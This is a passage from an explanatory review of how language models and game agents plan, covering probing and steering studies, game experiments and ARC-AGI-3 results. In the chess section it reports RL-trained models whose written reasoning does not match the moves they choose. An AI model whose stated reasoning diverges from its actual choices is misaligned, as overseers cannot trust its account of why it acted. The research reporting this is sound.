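Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello to predict the next move. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of it. The first found that the network's activations represent the state of the board. The second showed that a linear probe can read the board state from the activations, and that changing this representation changes the moves the network predicts. Researchers have also found representations of the board in chess models.

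A network that tracks the current position may still be unable to use that information for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a stricter test, the inductive bias probe. It repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets consistent with a supposed world model, then checks whether the fitted model extrapolates as the world model would. In Othello, for example, two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If a model treats the two differently in a new task, it may have learned shortcuts for predicting moves rather than the structure of the game.

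Other evidence shows gaps in what models learn this way. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, cite findings that Othello-GPT tracks the board and the legal moves but fails to generalise to abstractions such as the board's symmetries. The general language models in Hwang and colleagues' chess experiments did much worse, since none could write out the position after a few moves. Gaps like these limit how far ahead a model can usefully plan. A model that predicts the effect of each move correctly 90% of the time gets a sequence of five moves right only 59% of the time.

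### Planning a word ahead

A rhyming couplet is easier to write if the second rhyme is chosen before the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) recounts how researchers at Anthropic found this kind of planning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for one concept, and the model's feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words before it. When the researchers altered such features, the model ended the line with a different word and wrote different words before it to fit.

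Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show in which stage of training the model learned to plan rhymes.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later. The representation must also cause the model to write a context that the word fits into. The second condition excludes many apparent cases. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was. Reading a future word with a probe doesn't show planning, because a probe could also predict the future tokens of a model that only counts in twos.

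Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and features for words such as "accountant" were active before it chose the article. Setting these features to zero made the models write "an" less reliably. Making the features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed sharply raised its success rate.

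In this task the models plan only one word ahead. On 985 rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they rarely adapted the rest of the line to it. These Qwen models had also received instruction tuning after pretraining, so the experiments show what a language model can plan without writing anything down, but they don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

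### What reasoning training reuses

Reasoning models write out much more of their planning, including steps such as setting a subgoal, checking a result, or abandoning a failed approach. RL could teach a model to perform these steps, or teach it when to use steps it already knows.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate these possibilities by steering a base model, which has had no reasoning training, to behave more like its reasoning version. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into recurring components, on sentences the reasoning model had written. This gave 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step for each model. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes the model take that kind of step.

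Finally, the researchers had the base model write answers while the reasoning model ran alongside it. The base model continued without help unless the two models predicted different next tokens. In that case, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add. If the steered base model did as well as the reasoning model, then it already had the necessary skills and lacked only a way to determine when to use them.

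The results depended on how the reasoning model had learned. These are the scores for three reasoning models that share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Reasoning model | Training after pretraining | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
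| QwQ-32B | Written demonstrations, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering just 5% to 12% of the tokens closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by RL. The researchers report 11% for distilled models, but the individual scores give about 8% for the four purely distilled models and 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. When the researchers replaced the learned vectors with random ones, the base model did worse than with no steering. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

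Although the average was 76%, steering closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder benchmarks for the larger RL-trained models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so much of what they learned from RL remains unexplained. The steered model also gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which signals every token where the two disagree. Deciding when to check a calculation may itself require considerable mathematical skill. Many reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, learned from both demonstrations and RL, so they may resemble QwQ-32B more than Open-Reasoner-Zero.

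Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a more limited kind of reuse in a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from R1's solutions. They studied backtracking, where the model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They gave the base model text in which the distilled model had backtracked, and computed a steering vector from the difference between the base model's activations about ten tokens before each backtrack and its average activations. Adding this vector to the distilled model made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect.

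The base model therefore already represented something that the reasoning model had learned, seemingly through distillation, to treat as a cue for backtracking. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' results for the same pair of models, where steering the base model closed none of the gap on average. The cue is only part of the mechanism, since Ward and colleagues found cases of backtracking without it and cases where it was present but the model did not backtrack. They examined only one model, which had not itself been trained by RL.

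### Tic-tac-toe before and after RL

Nagar and Tan compared models before and after RL on tic-tac-toe, a game simple enough for a program to find the best moves in all 5,478 positions. They used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the models chose a best move in 0.4% to 8.0% of positions, even when forced to use the required answer format. After training, they chose one in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup.

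Part of this gain probably comes from learning to name a legal move. In positions with at least five legal moves, a player choosing among them at random would pick a best move 39% of the time, because many positions have several best moves. The untrained models did far worse than that. The strongest trained model reached 64% in those positions, which is still well short of mastering the game.

The researchers trained probes on the models' activations before and after RL. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

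| What the probe had to read | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as a need to block | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Which positions are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.686 | 0.684 |

RL hardly changed what the probes could read, but it changed which information was most prominent. The stage of the game, which can be worked out by counting the pieces in the prompt, came to dominate the activations in the middle layers of the largest model. Strategic situations never became prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by relying more on information already explicit in the prompt rather than by forming new strategic concepts.

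The models' moves also suggest a shallow understanding of the board. When the researchers rotated or reflected a position, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when it received the board as a text diagram instead of a description in words.

But the probe results don't rule out planning. A score of 0.86 means the models had a fair amount of strategic information before RL, and training may have taught them to act on it. More importantly, the probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If a trained model worked out in writing that it had to block, the probes would have missed it.

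### Chess reasoning that doesn't match the move

A more direct test of written reasoning is whether it determines the answer. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' two chess models, described earlier, played about equally well after RL, but only the one fine-tuned on whole lines mostly kept its reasoning consistent with its moves. The difference shows in a language model's grades of their reasoning, which run from 1 to 10 and average its effectiveness, efficiency and agreement with the chosen move.

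| Fine-tuning data | Average grade before RL | Average grade after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly single best moves | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Mostly whole lines of play | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The two versions were almost level before RL, so the difference appeared during RL. The reward depended on the answer and did not require the reasoning to support it. In one example, the version trained on single moves considered moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, then answered with a move from b2 to b3.

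Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first version had learned to recognise good moves internally but explained them poorly in words. Training on whole lines may have taught the second version what follows from a move, which it could then write down. When two of the researchers rated how well the reasoning agreed with the move, their ratings correlated with the language model's ratings at only 0.68 and 0.43.

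### Four-in-a-row

A model's reasoning can agree with its move even if most of that reasoning had no influence on the move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for the parts that did. They had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns claiming any empty square on a 4-by-9 board and the first to complete a line of four wins. The game is much rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

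The researchers had complete reasoning traces for 14 of the models, 9,696 in total. They used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves the model considered. In a check against 140 trees made by a person, GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of cases and the entire tree right in 75%.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also won more when the researchers set it to a higher reasoning effort, which suggests the extra reasoning helps. But the stronger models differed from the weaker ones in how many first moves they considered. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference.

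The models' average maximum depth was between 1.0 and 3.5 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead in the same game, and that better players look further. Researchers read the models' depth from their text but inferred people's depth from their moves.

#### Which parts of the tree predict the move

To see how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for predicting the chosen move. Every rule scores positions with the same formula, which counts each side's unblocked pairs and threes and favours pieces near the centre. The full-tree rule scores the last position in each line and works backwards, assuming each player picks their best move. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move.

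Suppose a model considers moves A and B. The position after A scores 3, but the model writes down a reply that would reduce the score to −2. The position after B scores 1, and the best reply leaves the score at 1. The full-tree rule predicts that the model will choose B, while the myopic rule predicts A.

The myopic rule predicted every model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A third rule could give deeper positions any weight between zero and full, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model. In the earlier research on people, tree search had predicted moves better than a myopic rule.

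A player that is myopic in this sense can still defend itself, because the formula counts an opponent's three in a row without any lookahead, so the rule can favour a block. Models whose moves suggested they gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

#### Cutting parts of the reasoning

A rule that predicts a move well might still misdescribe how the model chose it. The researchers therefore deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose a move again using the reasoning that was left. In every condition, they also deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision.

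| What else the researchers deleted | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| All analysis of the most-discussed alternative | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

So the written reasoning influences the choice, but nearly all of that influence comes from paragraphs about the candidate move and its immediate consequences. Restoring the deeper analysis lowered the share of changed moves by at most 2.1 percentage points.

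This test may be flawed, because a model may look several moves ahead and then write that the candidate "looks strong". If the researchers classed that sentence as a comment on the first move, they would have left it in when they deleted the deeper analysis behind it, and the model could still have used the result of the deeper search. The myopic rule's better predictions are separate evidence, because they don't depend on the deletions. However, the full-tree rule assumes that the models would combine values in the textbook way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use deeper lines in some other way.

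They offer two further explanations for why the models ignore distant positions. Transformers may be bad at carrying values back through a tree that is scattered over a long text. Alternatively, ignoring distant positions may be sensible, because a model's predictions get less reliable the further ahead it looks. The second explanation would fit the gaps in language models' knowledge of game positions.

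A language model can learn to act on a search it writes out. Schultz and colleagues trained the board-game model described earlier on examples of search. It preferred the wrong move until it wrote out a search tree and found the winning capture. Chen and colleagues suggest that getting models to use deep look-ahead may require rewarding them explicitly for it.

### Values that are represented but not used

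A model might also fail to use what it has worked out internally. Luo and colleagues studied this with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the model had to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares and a record of what it had seen before. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on only 13% of maps, and in 81% of its attempts it went back and forth between the same moves at least once. The larger Qwen model reached the goal on 58% of maps.

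The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the value of each possible move, which they defined by the shortest remaining route on the part of the map revealed so far. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe rated the best move highest but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

They found a similar gap in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find a product that matches a request. They estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that point 40 times and averaging the rewards. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of the comparisons, and the reverse was true in 8% to 13%.

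Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. It resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the network represents a winning line but plays another move. Nagar and Tan report a related case in tic-tac-toe, where probes could perfectly distinguish positions that can't occur in a real game from those that can, yet the models responded to the impossible positions with ordinary moves. This is less surprising, because nothing in training required the models to treat impossible positions differently.

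The grid probe may overstate what the models compute. It learned from 1,200 maps, and the activations also contain the map, so it might have combined simpler facts into an estimate that the models never compute. The probe did rank moves correctly where the agent had to make a detour, while a simple measure of distance to the goal ranks those moves incorrectly. But pushing the activations in the direction the probe reads had little consistent effect on the models' choices, so the models may not rely on that information in that form.

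Luo and colleagues got better results by measuring how activations normally differ between better and worse options, then adding that difference to the model's activations to favour the move the probe ranked highest. This raised success on the grid from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 59% to 68% for the larger one and from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B. In WebShop, the average reward rose for all three models, and the largest gain was from 0.36 to 0.45. On the grid, however, the steering program also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move, which may account for some of the improvement.

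These experiments show that the gap exists in current kinds of language-model agents, but they don't show whether RL narrows it, because they didn't compare any model before and after RL.

### Comparison with agents trained from scratch

The evidence for planning several moves ahead inside the network is stronger for the game agents than for the language models. Researchers can redirect the Sokoban agent by changing its stored routes, and cutting the link from a later move changes Leela's first move. In the language models above, the clearest evidence of internal planning covers the next word or two. Their written plans go further, but the deeper parts seem to have little effect on their choices. One likely reason is the training signal: Leela's network learns from a search of every position and the Sokoban agent gets a reward for each box, while GRPO gives a whole answer a single score,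 whether or not the deeper lines helped. But the comparison is uneven, because each game agent trained at length on one game and the language models in the four-in-a-row tournament were generalists. A language model trained as intensively on one game might plan as deeply.

Newer or larger language models might also plan differently from those studied. The tic-tac-toe models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the models that Venhoff and colleagues and Luo and colleagues studied had at most 32 billion. Hanna and Ameisen found that latent planning improved with size, so larger models may do more of it than these small ones. The four-in-a-row study includes much larger models, such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, but they date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also played in the four-in-a-row tournament, but their developers release only summaries of their reasoning, so Chen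 and colleagues could not test whether these models act on the deeper lines they consider.

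## How both kinds of agent do on unfamiliar tasks

The Sokoban agent can plan on boards it has never seen, but it would need more training if the player could also pull boxes. A general planner would have to handle new rules and goals without more training. Researchers call several different kinds of agent general. Some use one algorithm that can learn many tasks but trains a separate network for each. Others are single networks that adapt to new tasks within a family that people designed. Language-model agents are single networks that accept new goals in ordinary words.

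### Breadth without human data

AlphaZero and MuZero are general only as algorithms, since every game needs its own network. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues first described in 2023, is a more general algorithm. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including Atari games, simulated robot control and Minecraft, but it still needed a new network for each task. DreamerV3 learns a world model from experience and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. It learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft this way without human examples, although it also received a reward for each milestone along the way. The trained agent acts directly from its policy, without using the world model, so it does only background planning.

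DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023), is a single network that can learn a new task without changes to its weights. It trained in XLand, a simulator that generates three-dimensional rooms, goals, and rules for combining objects. A rule might turn a pyramid and a sphere into a cube when they touch, and the agent may have to discover this by trying. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so RL rewards it for using its first attempts to find out the rules. On hand-designed tasks it had not trained on, it improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

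Kinetix, which researchers at Oxford released in 2024, generates two-dimensional physics puzzles. The agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. After training on a huge number of random puzzles, one network could solve some hand-designed puzzles on its first attempt. With further RL on harder puzzles, it learned faster than a network that started from random weights, and it solved some puzzles that the other never did. So an agent can acquire a useful prior from reward alone if it has enough varied tasks to practise on.

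People supplied that variety by writing the generators. XLand's goals are all built from a fixed set of objects and relations, and in Kinetix the goal never changes. Neither agent could follow an instruction such as "lose as fast as possible". A language model can interpret this instruction because pretraining taught it what the words mean, though it may still plan badly, as the four-in-a-row experiments showed.

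### Games without instructions

The closest thing to a common test of the two kinds of agent is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, the agent gets no instructions and isn't told the objective. It has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. In one early game, the player carries a symbol across a map and must transform it until it matches another symbol. In another game, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches a given height.

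The games' designers excluded anything that depends on language or trivia, which removes one advantage of a model pretrained on text. People can solve all the games without training.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at launch for each completed level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

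The human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions, an agent that needed 20 would score 25%, and one that needed 100 would score 1%. Agents that try everything until something works therefore score close to zero, even if they finish the level.

### Small networks in the preview contest

Before the full release of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize held a contest in the summer of 2025 with three public games for development and three hidden ones for the final test. Each game had 8 to 10 levels, and later levels introduced new rules. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the limits on time and speed allowed at most 96,000 steps per game. The organisers ranked entries by the number of levels completed.

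The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small convolutional network that learned by RL while it played. These are four of the entries that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists:

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network trained during play | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states and a small value network | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
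| Fluxonian | Language model with a specialised programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model with video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |

Agents that learned during play completed more levels, but the entries with language models used far fewer actions. StochasticGoose, which learned during play, averaged about 14,000 actions per completed level, compared with about 2,400 for Fluxonian, which used a language model. Fluxonian also had a higher efficiency score than Blind Squirrel, though it completed less than half as many levels.

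StochasticGoose's network predicted which actions would change the screen. In one game, it clicked nearly 350 times with no effect before it learned which objects responded, then concentrated on those. This is a sensible way to explore, but it isn't planning, because the network didn't predict where a sequence of actions would lead. ARC Prize concluded that random search could beat some of the preview games, and said it would design later games to resist random search.

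The contest therefore provides little evidence of how well agents trained from scratch could do. StochasticGoose had to learn each game from nothing in a few hours, whereas AdA and the Kinetix agent had practised on an enormous range of tasks before being tested. No contest entry in the table had comparable preparation without human data.

### Scores of the large language models

Large language models did badly at first. When ARC Prize released the full benchmark in March 2026, the best of them scored 0.37%, and a revision of the results in April put Claude Opus 4.6 in front with 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Then the scores rose quickly:

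| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

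The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, so they are less certain than the earlier ones.

ARC Prize also ran a contest in 2026 for systems that work offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the group behind StochasticGoose, won it with a score of 72.56%. In its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the runner-up reports scoring 1.40 points less than Tufa Labs and nearly 12 points more than third place.

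By then, StochasticGoose's developers had switched to a pretrained model. According to ARC Prize, the successor they entered for a prize earlier in the year ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The team attributed its progress to better base models and their ability to handle images, not to hand-built tools. Another prize-winning entry used OpenAI's pretrained gpt-oss-120b and did best with all its added components switched off.

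A network trained from scratch earned a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2, an older test. Faisal mentions that the network, which has 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The best contest entry scored 91.25% on the private test. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles, so the 35.69% score doesn't show that such a network can explore or plan.

### Why the harness matters

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It shows the model each screen, sends the model's actions to the game, and controls how much the model can still see of its earlier work.

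With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation. Astra's score depended heavily on this difference, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* documents:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
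|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning usually helped a lot with the Standard harness, although the lowest nonzero setting did worse than no reasoning. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. In the games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

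OpenAI had made a similar argument about its previous model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning and compact its context, it solved all six levels.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that a harness built for the benchmark would be unfair, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interprets this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. A result from March shows why he objects to specially built harnesses. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

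Planners especially need to keep their reasoning. An agent that works out a ten-move route but loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the rest of the route nine more times, or write it down well enough to follow. The Sokoban agent keeps its plans in memory between moves, and people playing ARC-AGI-3 remember what they were trying to do. The Provider Adapter score is therefore a better estimate of how well Astra can plan in these games. The Standard score is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions.

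Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also printed. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With reasoning kept, they rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, though OpenAI ran the Sol test and ARC Prize ran the Astra test.

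### How Astra plays

Astra kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did, and which changes it intended to make, in order. One plan listed three adjustments to the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. These notes contain a world model and a sequence of future actions, two of the things a planner needs. But they don't prove that Astra used them to choose its moves, because nobody altered the notes to see whether the moves changed.

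In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements, then added another to check its predictions against what happened. Across the games, it built search algorithms and planners as it needed them. Astra wrote its own search for a game whose rules it had just worked out, whereas DeepMind's programmers wrote AlphaZero's tree search. The human players didn't have these tools, so Astra's results in this test aren't comparable with theirs.

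Astra also needed little experience of each game. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. For this comparison, ARC Prize used the median among people who completed the level, an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Even so, Astra used far fewer actions than StochasticGoose, which took thousands per level. Pretraining is expensive, but it may partly explain why an agent can learn a new game so quickly.

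We can't tell from the scores how much of this comes from pretraining and how much from RL, because nobody tested a version of Astra without one of them. The large improvement between March and September suggests that pretraining on text was not enough by itself, since the weak March models were pretrained too.

### How unfamiliar the games are

The later models may have had practice with similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, but even without access to the hidden games, the company could have collected worked examples of similar puzzles or used RL to reward exploration and rule discovery.

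Results on Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles are consistent with this. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder adds that these tests can't identify what data Anthropic used.

If the developers did train on this type of game, Opus 5, like AdA, practised on a family of tasks before meeting new members of it. Handling new tasks from a familiar family is a real ability, but it is narrower than competence in any environment. ARC-AGI-3 also covers only part of what a general planner would face. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

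### Language models against chess engines

Language models have a broader range than specialised agents but have been weaker at the games those agents were trained to play. In the chess tests described earlier, OpenAI's o3 solved a far smaller share of puzzles than DeepMind's small chess network, although the puzzles differed. Engines that search are stronger than both. These results date from 2025 or before, so they don't show how well Astra plays. But general training is unlikely to give a model as much knowledge of one game as the small network learned from Stockfish.

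The gap doesn't necessarily come from using a language model, since Schultz and colleagues' board-game model reached grandmaster level using tree search. A general agent with access to a computer could also run Stockfish. For a game with known rules and unlimited practice, the specialist is still the better choice. In ARC-AGI-3, where an agent can't practise beforehand on the game it will face, the pretrained models do far better than anything else tested.

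### Hybrid agents

Some agents combine a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's kind of search, and they differ in what they take from pretraining.

DeepMind's AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. A language model suggests the next steps of a proof, and a tree search explores them. AlphaProof learned by RL on about 80 million formal problems, most of which another language model had translated from ordinary mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, but it took up to three days to do so.

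Pretraining on code and mathematics, followed by training on human-written proofs, taught AlphaProof which proof steps are likely to be sensible. It therefore started reinforcement learning more likely than a random policy to try useful steps. Lean computes the exact result of each step, so AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, had a perfect simulator and didn't need to learn a world model.

In most environments, there is no such simulator. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, let the agent learn one from scratch and use a pretrained model only to suggest actions. Their agent runs a MuZero-style search over its learned world model. At the root of the tree, it mixes two priors:

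P(a) = (1 − α) × π_WM(a) + α × π_LLM(a)

Here π_WM is the policy learned alongside the world model, π_LLM comes from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and α is 0.5. Below the root, the search uses only π_WM, because positions there exist only as lists of numbers inside the world model, with no description a language model could read.

In one text adventure, the agent kept walking north into a closet and south out of it. The world model still gave the highest probability to north, while the language model gave the highest probability to west, which led back to the hallway. If the world model had given west a probability of 4% and the language model 80%, an equal mixture of the two would have given it 42%, enough for the search to explore it in depth.

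The language model learns from the world model in turn. After every 2,000 updates to the world model, the language model gets 200 updates, with the advantage

A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(zₜ₊ₙ) − v(zₜ)

where r is the reward, v the world model's estimate of future reward, z its hidden state, and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An action earns a positive advantage if the next n steps go better than the world model expected. The language model thus gets separate feedback on each action, whereas GRPO as DeepSeek used it gives a whole answer one score.

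Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, the same kind of agent without a language model, on four text adventures. PriorZero reached high scores much sooner in two and finished higher in the other two. On 18 grid-world tasks with instructions in English, both agents learned at a similar rate at first, and PriorZero finished slightly ahead, scoring 0.82 to UniZero's 0.79. On one task that combined several skills, PriorZero scored 0.96, while UniZero learned nothing useful.

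The researchers also removed parts of the system in two of the games. A language model that stayed fixed helped early but held the agent back later, as its suggestions stopped fitting what the agent needed. Training the language model from the start failed badly in Zork, the harder game, because the world model's estimates were still noise. Without tree search, the agent failed in both games. They ran each failed variant only once, so small differences between variants mean little.

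PriorZero supports a limited role for pretraining, which helped the agent choose what to try but left it to learn the results of its actions from experience. Text adventures suit a language model, however, and Zork, first sold in 1980, has many published walkthroughs, some of which may have been in Qwen's training data. The benefit could be smaller in a game that nobody has written about.

### Forecasts about learning from experience

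David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and the RL pioneer Richard Sutton argue in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will soon matter much less. They expect developers to run out of high-quality text, and point out that text can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They think agents should learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. Such agents might also learn to reason in ways that don't resemble human thought. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in 2026 to pursue this approach, and it has raised $1.1 billion. The funding shows investors' confidence in Silver but isn't evidence that the approach works.

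The essay's forecast is easier to defend than the claim that agents should start from random weights. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which began with human proofs before it generated far more of its own. If RL produced most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3, those scores also fit the forecast. They don't support removing pretraining, because the leading entries are language models. Each level of the games also has a clear end, while many real-world tasks have no measurable effect that captures what people want.

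Han and colleagues do argue for removing it. They believe next-token prediction encourages a model to learn correlations between words instead of a method, and that this leaves the model in a "local minimum" that later RL can't easily escape. Besides the Go experiment described earlier, they tested language models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the rules in the prompt. One language has only eight commands, and the other lays out programs on a grid and runs them in several directions. The models averaged about 12% in the first language and 29% in the second, although the tasks would have been easy for them in Python.

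OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL after pretraining, did much better than other models in the eight-command language. It copied a five-character string correctly 95% of the time, while no other model exceeded 9%, but it sorted a five-item list correctly only 1% of the time. Han and colleagues read this as a sign of the benefits of RL, but it is equally a sign that RL can make a pretrained model more adaptable. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are now much stronger evidence of that. A model that improved from 7.8% to 62.7% in one generation doesn't appear to be stuck. Opus 5's poor result with unfamiliar combinations of rules fits Han and colleagues' view better, since it suggests some of the progress depends on having seen similar puzzles.

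Han and colleagues think reasoning learned on artificial tasks could transfer to language. They cite the common practice of training models on computer code before natural language, and a finding that a transformer with random weights can learn some algorithmic tasks when researchers train only its input and output layers. But people write code, so the first example shows transfer between two kinds of human writing. The second shows that random networks contain useful structure, but it doesn't show that RL can turn that structure into general reasoning. Han and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen artificial tasks could confine a model much as human text does, and that generating experience during training may take too much computation for large models. They also acknowledge that knowledge and reasoning may be inseparable. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain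 cup instead of a metal one might be reasoning about heat or just following habit.

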